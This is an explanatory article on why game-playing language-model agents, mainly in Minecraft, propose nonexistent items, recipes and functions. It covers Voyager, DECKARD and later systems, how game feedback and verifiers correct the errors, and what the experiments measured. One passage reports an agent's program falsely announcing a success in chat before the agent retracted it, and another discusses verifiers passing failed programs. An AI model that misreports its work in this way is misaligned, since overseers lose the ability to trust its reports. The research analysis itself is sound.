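# Hallucinated actions in game-playing language-model agents: why models propose items and recipes that do not exist, and how feedback corrects them

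## What a hallucinated action is and how a game rejects it

A hallucinated action is a step proposed by a language model that refers to an item, object, function or recipe that does not exist in its environment. The term extends "hallucination", the usual word for fluent but false statements by language models, from sentences to behaviour. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise treats these errors as fabricated or misjudged behaviours that can arise at any stage of an agent's work. A chatbot that invents a recipe misinforms its reader, while an agent that tries to carry one out wastes time and may go on to gather materials for an item that cannot be made.

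Much of the research uses games, especially Minecraft, in which the player digs up blocks and combines them into tools, furniture and buildings. Games suit this research because their rules are explicit. Researchers can check whether a proposed action was a hallucination by looking up the item in the game's code.

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, which in a game is a character. When a language model drives the character, the program runs in a loop. It first describes the inventory, nearby blocks, task and outcome of the last action in text. The model reads this observation and writes the next action. Because the model only reads and writes text, another program has to turn its output into events in the game. A controller handles movement and converts "mine iron" into walking, turning and swinging a pickaxe. The game's feedback goes into the next prompt,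 and the loop repeats. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) presents MINDcraft, a Minecraft platform that follows this pattern, except that the model must request most observations through commands such as !nearbyBlocks.

### Crafting in Minecraft

A new Minecraft player starts with bare hands and breaks a tree for logs. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. Four planks make a crafting table, which has a three-by-three crafting grid. The player's inventory screen has only a two-by-two grid, as Windows Central's *Minecraft guide to basic crafting* explains. At the table, three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe. The player can use it to mine stone, which drops as cobblestone, and three cobblestone with two more sticks make a stone pickaxe. *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents play Minecraft together, includes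 this whole chain, with quantities, in its prompt.

The crafting table takes 4 planks, the sticks 2 and the wooden pickaxe 3, for a total of 9. The player needs three logs, because two give only 8 planks.

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024), a test set built on the crafting screen alone, counts 634 recipes. Some are shapeless, so the right ingredients can go anywhere in the grid, while shaped recipes also need them in the right squares. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) represents the whole system as a dependency graph, where an arrow (u, q, v) means that obtaining item v takes q units of item u. The wooden pickaxe has two incoming arrows for its ingredients, (plank, 3, wooden pickaxe) and (stick, 2, wooden pickaxe). The graph has no loops, and a wrong arrow near its base breaks every plan that depends on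 that arrow.

### Four errors, three of them hallucinations

The simplest error is naming an item that does not exist. In *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing programs, and one program tried to craft an acacia axe. The game has planks made of acacia wood, but an axe made from them is just a wooden axe. The attempt ended with the message "No item named acacia axe".

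A false recipe for a real item is harder to spot because every item it names exists. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel. Both items are real, but cobblestone does not burn. A plan to make a wooden pickaxe from planks alone would fail in the same way, because the recipe also needs sticks.

Agents that write code can also call functions that do not exist. Voyager gave GPT-4 a fixed set of functions for moving, mining and crafting, but GPT-4's programs sometimes called others that nobody had written.

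A real action can also fail for lack of materials. *BAR* (2025), which presents a Minecraft planner that reasons backward from its goal, includes an exchange in which the model plans to mine two logs, turn them into eight planks, and craft sticks, a table and a wooden pickaxe. Every item and recipe is real. But the sticks take two planks and the table takes four, leaving two when the pickaxe needs three, so the last step fails. This action is infeasible rather than hallucinated, because the same command works once the agent has cut another log. More wood would not help an agent craft an acacia axe, because the game has no such item. This difference in remedy is the main reason to separate infeasible actions from the other three errors.

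Researchers define hallucinated actions differently. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of household tasks, uses a definition close to the scheme above. It separates hallucinated objects and actions from planning errors such as a missing step, where the model has the character walk off without first standing up. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It counts an action as hallucinated only if it conflicts with the model's instructions, history or current observation, as when the model clicks a button that is not on the screen. Errors that come only from a lack of domain knowledge do not count, so the cobblestone fuel would be a hallucination only if the prompt had listed the valid fuels. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any action that does not reduce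 the expected time left to finish the task, which would include a pointless walk around a tree.

A definition based on what the environment contains falls between these two. It makes cases easy to decide, because we don't need to know what the model had read or whether the action would have helped. But the same label then covers both ignorance and misreading, which may need different fixes.

### Why a language model proposes illegal actions

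A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an output y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, following a prompt x, the probabilities multiply:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Let s be the current state of the game and x(s) the prompt that describes it. Let A(s) be the legal set: all the commands whose functions, items and recipes exist in the environment. The probability that the model's next output falls outside the legal set is then

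P(outside A(s)) = 1 − Σ P(a | x(s)), summed over all a in A(s).

The first formula does not include A(s), the set of legal actions. The game's code defines this set, and the model has access only to descriptions of it, from the guides and forum posts in its training data and from whatever the prompt adds. The model does not check a finished command against the set. Better training and a better prompt shift probability into A(s), often nearly all of it, but ordinary sampling over the full vocabulary leaves some outside.

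To identify infeasible actions, let E(s) be the set of actions in A(s) that would succeed in state s. Crafting a wooden pickaxe is always in A(s), but it is in E(s) only when the planks, sticks and a table are at hand. In Minecraft, E(s) changes with almost every block the character picks up. A(s) hardly changes during play, but it does change between versions of the game. For example, Minecraft had no copper sword in 2023, and the release notes for version 1.21.9 list one.

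The model may assign a high probability to "acacia axe", even though the game has no such item, because the phrase combines two patterns found in real item names. The game has acacia planks, and it has wooden, stone and iron axes. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Even a small chance of an illegal action at each step adds up over a long task. White and colleagues' tasks take more than 20 steps on average. If the model put 2% of its probability outside A(s) at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one illegal action in 20 steps would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real steps are not independent. A model that has a recipe wrong will often propose it again, so illegal actions cluster.

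### Free text, code and menus

The interface, the form in which the model has to write its choice, affects how much of that probability turns into attempted actions. Minecraft researchers have used several interfaces. The oldest, which White and colleagues trace to the MineRL competitions, offers raw inputs such as "jump" and "use". An agent can't hallucinate a keypress when choosing from such a short list, but agents needed long, specialized training to play this way. Language models mostly choose higher-level actions.

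With free text, the model writes a sentence or a loosely formatted command, and all four errors remain possible. A template narrows the possibilities only a little. TextCraft, a text game that imitates Minecraft's crafting, accepts commands of the form "craft this using that", which fixes the verbs but lets the model name any item. The prompt in *BiPACE* (2026), a training method tested on TextCraft, therefore includes the instruction "do not invent new recipes". This can make invented recipes less likely, but it doesn't prevent the model from proposing them.

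When an agent acts by writing code, a call to an undefined function stops the program with an error, so the missing function can never affect the game. Item names, however, are usually strings in the code, and the interpreter accepts "acacia axe" like any other string. The error comes only when a library function looks up the name. The interpreter also accepts code that relies on a false recipe or missing materials, and the action fails only when the game rejects it. MINDcraft falls between free-form code and a fixed menu of actions. The model chooses from 47 ready-made commands, such as !givePlayer("randy", "oak log", 4), and fills in the arguments.

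A fixed menu lists complete actions and lets the model choose one. Here a menu in the prompt differs from a menu that software enforces. One of the prompts in *PilotRL* (2025), another training method, is of the first kind: it restricts the model to the actions listed as available, and an off-list answer simply counts as invalid. Models do give such answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) found that a small model choosing from a supplied list on live websites went off the list in 32.6% of its actions. To enforce a menu, the software can score each listed option by the model's own probability and draw from the list alone:

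P(a | menu) = P(a | x(s)) / Σ P(b | x(s)), summed over all b in A(s).

Everything outside the list now has probability zero. The division also hides how much probability the model had originally put outside the list. If the legal options held only 2% of the probability before, they now hold all of it.

| Interface | Invented name | False recipe | Missing function | Missing materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
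| Free text | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Code | possible until a lookup fails | possible | cannot run | possible |
| Enforced menu of complete actions | impossible | cannot be issued as one command, but can still shape a plan | impossible | impossible only if the menu leaves out what the inventory cannot support |

Menus help least with the errors in the false-recipe column. In Plancraft the agent mostly moves items between numbered slots, so it cannot type the name of an item that does not exist. But it can still make legal moves based on a false recipe, such as laying planks in the grid without sticks and expecting a pickaxe. Lee and colleagues restrict their agent to three verbs (mine, craft and smelt), but the dependency graph that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for the agent still contained invented items as ingredients.

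*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to combine the benefits of a menu with free text. The researchers listed all 47,522 action steps permitted by VirtualHome, a household simulator. The language model wrote each step freely, and a second model turned that step and every permitted one into vectors. The software then chose a permitted step, mainly by how close its vector was to that of the written step, with some weight for how probable the language model's own phrase had been. The chosen step replaced the original in the prompt, so later steps built on it. For Codex, an OpenAI model for code, the share of plans that the simulator could execute rose from 18% to 79%. Much of the increase came from matching, since the full method without it reached only 31%.

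Human judges rated fewer plans as correct after translation. The share fell from 65% to 55% for Codex and from 78% to 66% for GPT-3. Neither drop is much larger than its standard error, but both point the same way, and Huang and colleagues identify causes. Matching works when the model means a permitted step but words it differently, as when it writes "open TV" for "switch on TV". It works badly when no single permitted step covers the idea, as with brushing teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste. In Minecraft, the nearest match for "acacia axe" might be "wooden axe", which is what the agent needs. It might also be "acacia planks", in which case the game would report a success and the mistake would go unnoticed.

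### What comes back after a failure

When an agent submits an illegal or infeasible action, its chance of recovering depends partly on the feedback the game returns. One way to rank feedback is by how many explanations for the failure it leaves open, but this ranking describes what the feedback contains, not how much it has been shown to help.

The least informative rejection gives no message at all. In the crafting game used in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), mining a block with too weak a pickaxe leaves the block unchanged, and the agent has to compare the world before and after to learn that the action failed.

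A bare failure message doesn't show why an action failed. The line "Craft 1 wooden_pickaxe failed" in *BAR* could result from a false recipe or a shortage of planks. The model did work out that it was short of planks, but it could see its inventory after every step and compare it with a correct recipe. If the recipe had been wrong, the same reasoning would have led it to look for the wrong material.

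"No such item" is more useful, because it identifies one error and shows that gathering more materials won't help. The wording has to be exact, though. In a TextCraft exchange printed in *ADaPT* (2023), which presents a planning method, the agent tries to fetch a dark oak sign and gets back "Could not find dark oak sign". The sign exists in the game but wasn't available to fetch, and the agent goes on to craft one.

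The most informative reply lists what is missing. Voyager's crafting function could return that it was unable to make a stick "because I need: 2 more planks". In *SoMi-ToM*, one agent says it has its logs, tries to make planks, and is told that it lacks the resources and that the recipe requires one oak log. Such a reply confirms that the item exists and gives the quantity to collect. It also reveals part of the true recipe, which can correct a false one if the model acts on the message rather than on what it remembers.

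Feedback can vary this widely within a single environment. Plancraft returns a specific error when an agent moves an item into the slot it came from or gives a quantity out of range. When the agent fills the grid with ingredients that match no recipe, the output slot stays empty.

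## Voyager: items that do not exist and the loop that catches them

Voyager, the 2023 agent whose program tried to craft an acacia axe, gets unusually detailed feedback from its game, so it is a good case for seeing which hallucinations feedback can fix. Wang and colleagues built it to explore Minecraft without a fixed goal or anyone choosing its tasks. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, and judges whether the program worked. Each of these jobs has its own prompt containing different information. Whether Voyager recovers from an invented item depends largely on which prompts include the error message.

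### How the agent works

The task proposer, which Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum, chooses tasks with the overall goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". Its prompt describes the character's inventory and surroundings and lists the tasks completed and failed so far, but it doesn't list the items that exist. GPT-4 replies with one short instruction in a fixed format, such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". Once the agent has completed 15 tasks, the prompt also includes questions and answers about the game. The cheaper GPT-3.5 writes these, optionally with the help of a Minecraft wiki.

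The code writer turns the task into JavaScript. Its programs run on Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling a Minecraft character from code. Wang and colleagues added a set of simpler functions, including mineBlock, craftItem and smeltItem, and put the source code of most of them in the prompt.

Voyager adds each program that has worked to its skill library. For each new task, it finds the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best and includes them in the code writer's prompt, so a program for a stone pickaxe can call an older one for sticks. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

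After each run, the code writer gets three kinds of feedback. Environment feedback is the game's chat log, where the crafting and mining functions post their progress and problems. Execution errors come from the interpreter when a program breaks. Self-verification comes from a separate GPT-4 prompt, which contains the task and the character's state after the run. This verifier returns true or false and, if false, suggests how to complete the task. The code writer gets up to four attempts. Voyager adds the program to its library if one succeeds, or adds the task to the list of failures if none do. The proposer then suggests another task.

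### From acacia axe to wooden axe

Wang and colleagues print parts of the axe program before and after its correction. In the first version, GPT-4 defined a function named craftAcaciaAxe, with a comment giving the recipe as three acacia planks and two sticks. The function passed the name "acacia_axe" to craftItem, and its next line would have posted "Acacia axe crafted." to the chat. But craftItem could not find the name in a table of the game's items, so it stopped the program with the error "No item named acacia axe" and the number of the faulty line.

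The revised function is called craftWoodenAxe and requests a "wooden_axe". Its comment still lists three acacia planks and two sticks, which do make a wooden axe. So GPT-4 had the right recipe from the start and only got the item's name wrong, which was the mistake the error message identified.

A second example, about a stone shovel, calls for the opposite response. The program didn't crash, but the chat log showed that the agent could not make a stick "because I need: 2 more planks", and could not make the shovel because it needed two more sticks. GPT-4 kept the goal and rewrote the code to count the sticks and planks and, if there are too few, mine an acacia log and craft what is missing.

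A bare "crafting failed" in both cases would have left GPT-4 to guess which response was right.

The crafting function also protects the agent from some false recipes. A program passes it only the name of the item, and the function gets the recipe from the game's own data. An agent that wrongly remembers a recipe will therefore gather the wrong things, and then receive a message naming the right ones. (How this holds up when someone changes the recipes is a separate question, which the makers of a later agent called ADAM tested.)

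Wang and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the method. They don't report how often an error message led to a correct fix.

### The hallucinations its makers list

Wang and colleagues name several hallucinations that remained despite all this feedback. The code writer's mistakes included the cobblestone fuel and the missing functions mentioned earlier. The proposer sometimes proposed tasks that called for a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed.

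Calls to functions that do not exist are the easiest errors for the loop to handle, because the error message includes the function's name. A lack of information is an unlikely cause, since the prompt lists the available functions.

GPT-4's use of cobblestone as fuel is harder to explain. The smelting function in the prompt looks up the fuel's name, puts the fuel in the furnace, waits 12 seconds and tries to remove the result. Cobblestone is a real item, so the lookup succeeds, and nothing in the printed code tests whether the fuel burns. The prompt did include a valid fuel, oak planks, in the example beside the function. One possible explanation is that players build furnaces out of cobblestone, so the two words often occur together in guides. Wang and colleagues don't explain the mistake or say how often it occurred.

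The copper items are plausible guesses. Voyager obtained copper ingots in all three of its main runs, and the proposer's prompt encourages it to upgrade equipment "using better materials". Minecraft already had swords and chestplates of iron, gold and diamond. At the time, Voyager could craft copper into a lightning rod, a spyglass or a copper block, and it made each of these in at least one run, but it could not craft a copper weapon.

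### Why an invented task is harder to fix

Suppose the proposer sets the task of crafting a copper sword. The code writer's program calls craftItem with that name and stops because no such item exists. The same kind of error message let the code writer correct the acacia axe, but it can't correct this one because the mistake is in the task. It could craft an iron sword instead, but a correct verifier would compare the inventory with the task and reject it. No program can succeed, so the agent makes all four attempts and then gives up. If each attempt counts as one of the 160 prompting iterations in a run, a single invented item uses 2.5% of the run.

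The proposer also doesn't receive the information that would prevent a repeat. In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, only the code writer receives the execution error. The verifier receives the task and the character's state, and its prompt lets it report whether the task is done, but not that the task is impossible. The proposer is told only that the task failed, with the copper sword listed under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard".

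That heading is wrong for an item that doesn't exist. A task that is too hard today may be possible once the agent has better tools, and Wang and colleagues count it as a strength that the proposer can return to failed tasks later. If the failed task was to craft a copper sword, returning to it may use up another four attempts. The software also clears the error messages when a new task begins, so the code writer would have to discover the problem again.

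The acacia axe may have been easier for this reason. Wang and colleagues don't print the task that led to it. If the task was to get any axe, renaming the item solved it. If the task specified an acacia axe, success would have depended on the verifier accepting a wooden one.

Voyager's functions already look up items in a table, so the software could easily have checked each proposed item against that table before the first attempt. This would have stopped the copper sword, but not the use of cobblestone as fuel, because cobblestone is a real item.

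### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for up to 160 iterations each. They report that it obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods. They compared it with three general-purpose agent designs that they adapted to Minecraft: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action; Reflexion, which adds reflection on past mistakes; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, with the spread between runs and the number of runs that succeeded.

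| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Reflexion | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 94 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 135 ± 103 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
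| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

The gap between Voyager and the rest is large enough to be credible despite the small number of runs. The finer comparisons are less reliable. Voyager's lead at the diamond level comes from one successful run, and the skill library made no clear difference for wooden and stone tools.

Surprisingly, Reflexion never made a wooden tool, even though Wang and colleagues gave it environment feedback, execution errors and the self-verification module. It lacked the skill library and the task proposer. Voyager did well at the early levels without the library, so Reflexion probably failed because it had no proposer. Feedback on a failed program doesn't help an agent much if it has no sensible task to try next.

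Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Voyager one at a time. When they replaced the proposer with a random choice of tasks, the agent obtained 93% fewer items. They drew the random tasks from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained, so every item was real. The agent still did far worse than one that was occasionally given invented tasks, because it was given tasks it could not yet do, such as making a diamond sword before it had an iron pickaxe. For overall progress, a sensible order mattered much more than a guarantee that each item existed.

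Removing self-verification cut the number of items by 73%. Without a verifier, the agent couldn't tell when it had finished a task, so Wang and colleagues had it write four versions of the program for every task, even if the first one worked. At that rate, 160 iterations allow only 40 tasks. Some of the drop must come from this wasted effort, and the experiment can't separate it from the effect of undetected failures, so the 73% isn't the share of errors that the verifier catches.

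The paper gives no numbers for environment feedback and execution errors, the two channels that corrected the shovel and the axe. Wang and colleagues plot the results of removing each, but write only that the full system did better and that self-verification was the most important type of feedback. Removing either channel should therefore reduce the number of items obtained by less than 73%. The experiments count items obtained, not hallucinated actions, so even exact values wouldn't show how many invented names the error messages had corrected.

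### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier also relies on GPT-4's knowledge of the game, and it makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. Spiders drop string when they die, so new string in the inventory is a good sign of success. The verifier made this mistake although its prompt includes a similar example, in which rotten flesh shows that the agent has killed a zombie.

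A mistake like this makes the agent repeat a task it has already completed. If the verifier keeps making it, the task goes on the list of failures with the copper sword, and a working program never enters the library.

The verifier could also make the opposite mistake and pass a program that failed, because it sees the inventory only after the run. By the logic of the zombie example, an agent already carrying rotten flesh would pass without a fight. A bad program could then enter the library, and later programs could build on it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either mistake occurred.

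AutoGPT had no verifier and counted a subgoal as complete whenever the program ended without an execution error. This test would have missed a failure in which the program posted "I need: 2 more planks" in the chat and then finished normally.

### Copper swords since 2025

Copper swords and chestplates are now ordinary items in Minecraft. The release notes for version 1.21.9 list "Added Copper Equipment" and mention tools and armor. Viberg (2025) announced the update on the game's official website on September 30 in *Play The Copper Age today*. PC Gamer's *After four long years, Mojang is finally making copper useful in Minecraft* lists weapons among the additions.

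So the proposer's best-known hallucination would now be a reasonable task. GPT-4 had extended a real pattern in the game, and two years later the developers extended it in the same way. The original proposal was still wrong, because the agent couldn't have crafted the sword in the version it was playing. A claim that an item does not exist should therefore specify the game version.

A model's knowledge can also be newer than the game it plays, since researchers often test on older versions. Two of the 2026 studies discussed below used versions 1.20.4 and 1.21.1, which predate the copper update. A model that has read current guides would expect copper swords, which don't exist in those versions. More recent training data could therefore cause more hallucinations of this kind.

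### The same loop in 2026

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later work has kept the basic loop of writing code, running it and reading the result. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with eight experienced players. The players chose the tasks, such as getting bread or an iron pickaxe from a chest, so no model had to invent them. GPT-4o split each request into subtasks, asked about missing details and wrote Mineflayer code. A reviewer checked the code for basic errors before it ran.

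Of 216 subtasks, 71 (about 33%) failed. Mohan Doss and colleagues attribute 24 of these failures to code and execution, 10 to inventory and tools, 7 to misunderstood context, 6 to unclear references such as "the block I'm looking at", and 5 to navigation. They don't explain the other 19 or report a rate of invented items. Some of the code failures could involve invented items, but the examples they give are of other problems, such as a quantity that came out as "not a number".

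This design handles impossible tasks better than Voyager's, in which nobody could change the task during the four attempts. When a subtask fails, the player decides whether to retry it, go back a step or change the request. Five of the eight players completed a task that had failed earlier, for instance by simplifying the goal or specifying a location.

Newer models can keep the loop going for much longer. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) had four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon try to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They gave the agents Mineflayer, its pathfinding plugin, a one-paragraph objective and some general instructions, such as to check the result of every action. Mineflayer has basic commands for actions like crafting an item or digging a block, but the researchers added no helper functions like Voyager's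 and no separate task proposer. The agents defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 2,783 programs.

About 22% of the programs, or roughly 600, still ended in an error. Faldor and colleagues don't say how many of these errors involved invented items or functions, and they describe only a single run. But the result suggests that an agent can fail often and still finish a long task, as long as it learns from the failures.

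The agents kept what they learned in a shared memory, whereas Voyager's code writer loses its error messages with every new task. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a helper function with the fix appears in 655 later programs. Another time, an agent's program falsely reported a success in the chat, and the agent retracted the report two minutes later. The acacia axe program would have made a similar report if the error hadn't stopped it first.

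### Looking up names and finding hidden blocks

An agent can avoid some of these errors by checking before it acts. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in an environment that lets an agent look up the game's item names and recipes without using game time. A model unsure about copper swords could get an answer with one query, and that answer would be correct for the version in use. The lookup doesn't help a model that is confident but wrong, unless something prompts it to check.

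*EviCraft* mainly addresses a different kind of missing knowledge. In Voyager and similar agents, the function mineBlock searches the map data loaded around the character (up to 32 blocks away in Voyager), including blocks behind solid rock. If GPT-4 writes a command to mine diamond ore, the function can walk the character to ore that the agent has never seen. The command isn't a hallucination, because the ore exists, but it can succeed even if the model had no evidence that any ore was nearby.

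Yi and colleagues measured how much access to hidden blocks helps by running the same models with two sets of tools. Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the usual access, but in 32% to 40% when the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, found one in 72% of runs under the restriction. Voyager's results come from tools with the hidden access, so they partly reflect how well the tools find things.

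Yi and colleagues don't report a rate of invented items either. The nearest figure is the number of times an agent asked to collect a type of block when it knew of no blocks of that type. Over two hours of game time, this happened on average 21 to 264 times with the restricted tools, depending on the model, and 2 to 11 times with the usual ones. Most of these requests must have been for real blocks that the agent hadn't found yet, since the usual tools' access to hidden blocks wouldn't help with a block that doesn't exist. The figure counts infeasible actions without separating out any invented names.

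## DECKARD: Minecraft recipes written from memory

Voyager's crafting function took every recipe from the game's own data, so we can learn little from Wang and colleagues' experiments about how many recipes GPT-4 knew. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of knowledge directly in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* They had OpenAI's Codex list the requirements for 391 Minecraft items before any agent entered the game. They then gave the list, errors included, to an agent called DECKARD, which used it to decide what to try first.

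### The prompt

The prompt looked like the start of a computer program. Comments at the top asked for a Python dictionary, a data structure with named entries, containing "crafting recipes and requirements for minecraft items". Two finished entries followed as examples, for a diamond pickaxe and a diamond. Each entry had four fields: whether the item requires a crafting table, whether it requires a furnace, the tool needed to collect it, and the ingredients with their quantities. The diamond pickaxe takes two sticks and three diamonds. The diamond's recipe is empty because players mine it, and its tool is an iron pickaxe. The prompt ended with the name of the next item, and Codex filled in the rest.

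The researchers supplied the item names, so Codex couldn't invent an item to make, but it could still invent an ingredient or use a name that the simulator didn't recognise. For example, the simulator has "planks" and "reeds", which Codex sometimes called "wood" and "cane". Players use these names too, so the researchers' software translated them. Without that step, some correct recipes would have looked like hallucinations. Nottingham and colleagues don't report how many ingredients Codex invented.

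Codex also wrote four pairs of entries that depended on each other. In one, planks required a crafting table and a crafting table required planks. The software removed these loops because an agent following them could never start.

### What Codex got right

The table compares all 391 items with the 37 in Minecraft's tool tree. These 37 are the pickaxes, axes, shovels, swords and hoes, plus the things a player needs to make them, such as sticks, coal and a furnace.

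| Measure | All items | Tool items |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled as collectable or craftable | 57% | 100% |
| Correct on whether it needs a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| Correct ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| Exact recipe, including quantities | 55% | 69% |
| Items with a wrongly added requirement | 42% | 8% |
| Items with a missing requirement | 35% | 26% |

The first row is about whether players find an item in the world, like a log, or have to make it. Codex got this wrong for glass, which it listed as something to pick up without any tool, when players make it by smelting sand. The ingredients row ignores quantities, so any amounts of planks and sticks would count as correct for a wooden pickaxe. The last two rows count errors in the dependency graph built from the recipes.

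The ingredients row can't cover the same items as the first row. Any item with a correct ingredient list is also in the right category, so if both rows counted all 391 items, the ingredients score (66%) could not be higher than the category score (57%). The recipe rows probably leave out items that have no recipe.

About 34% of the recipes had the wrong ingredients, and another 11% had the right ingredients in the wrong amounts. These figures suggest that wrong ingredients were the most common error, but Nottingham and colleagues say wrong quantities were. They could still be right if they also counted wrong quantities in the recipes that had wrong ingredients.

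### Why tools did better

Nottingham and colleagues remark that the tool items are "more common", which suggests that they appeared more often in Codex's training data. The paper didn't count how often each recipe appears there, but the inference is plausible because almost every beginner's guide explains the wooden pickaxe, while few people write about purpur pillars.

Research on other kinds of facts supports it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answer a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents mention the things it asks about, and offered causal as well as correlational evidence. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

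quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. α and β are positive, so a larger model can partly make up for a rarer topic.

But tool recipes are also unusually regular. Of the 37 items, 25 are the same five tools in five materials, and the recipe for each kind of tool changes only in the material. A pickaxe always takes three units of the material and two sticks. The first example in the prompt showed this pattern, so Codex could have worked out the other pickaxes without remembering them. Both examples also belong to the tool group, which may have raised its score slightly. Comparing common but irregular recipes with rare but regular ones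 could separate the two explanations.

Extending a pattern could therefore explain both a correct recipe for a golden pickaxe and an invented item such as Voyager's acacia axe.

### Six recipes in a row

Before smelting a first iron ingot, a player starting with nothing has to craft planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a furnace. All six are in the tool group. If each recipe independently had an 81% chance of listing the right ingredients, the chance that all six did would be

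0.81⁶ ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

For exact recipes, the chance would be 0.69⁶, or about 11%. With the averages for all items, the two figures would be about 8% and 3%.

Independence is a simplification, because a model that knows how to make a wooden pickaxe probably also knows how to make a stone one. When errors cluster like this, more chains are entirely correct. In the extreme case, where the model gets all six recipes right or all six wrong, the chance of getting all six right would be the full 81%. The six recipes are also among the first that players learn, so Codex may have known them better than the average tool item.

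The 11% also understates how usable the recipes are, because a wrong quantity stops a plan only when it is too low. An agent that gathers four planks for a pickaxe can still make it and has one left over.

### What newer models remember

Codex dates from 2022. In 2025, Lee and colleagues made a similar measurement with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model. It listed the right ingredients for 23% of 75 items and the exact recipe for 8%. Of the items in the model's graph, 8% did not exist and 23% depended on one that didn't. The item lists differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of Codex, but they show that a newer small model doesn't necessarily know the recipes.

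*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested Minecraft knowledge more broadly, asking 27 models 700 questions based on a Minecraft wiki, such as what a skeleton horse drops when it dies. Answering from memory, the models averaged 24.3%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 54.1%. With five passages retrieved from the wiki, the average rose to 68.5%. Many of these facts are more obscure than a pickaxe recipe, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

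Thakur and colleagues also found that models sometimes deny the existence of items that are in the game. They asked about content added after the models' training data and the retrieved wiki pages ended. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game", although the game now has it. Without retrieval, 32.4% of all responses to such questions wrongly denied that the content existed. An agent that made this mistake would reject a task it could complete.

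A model that fails to recall a fact may also still have learned it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Each model had to complete the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and then answer ordinary questions about the same fact. Gemini-3-Pro could supply 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages, but without reasoning first it could reliably answer questions about only 63.3% of those. For popular pages the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Reasoning before answering helped most with the rare facts.

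If the same is true of recipes, a strong model that gives a false recipe may have the right one stored. Reasoning helped less reliably on the Minecraft questions. When the models answered from memory, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 23.8% to 38.5%, partly because the model declined fewer questions, but lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 17.1% to 12.2%.

Success in play is weaker evidence that a model remembered the recipes, because an agent can correct its mistakes along the way. In *Orak* (2025), a video-game benchmark, the three best models crafted six of eight Minecraft targets, including a diamond pickaxe, but failed at the enchanting table and the nether portal. These results don't show which recipes the models knew at the start.

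### How DECKARD uses the guess

DECKARD treats Codex's graph as a hypothesis. The agent has a separate crafting action for each item and, as with Voyager, the game supplies the real recipe. A false recipe in the graph can therefore only send the agent to gather the wrong materials.

DECKARD moves and collects things using a model already trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. For each item it needs to collect, it trains a small add-on to this model by trial and error. This training is slow, so a good guess about which items matter saves a lot of time.

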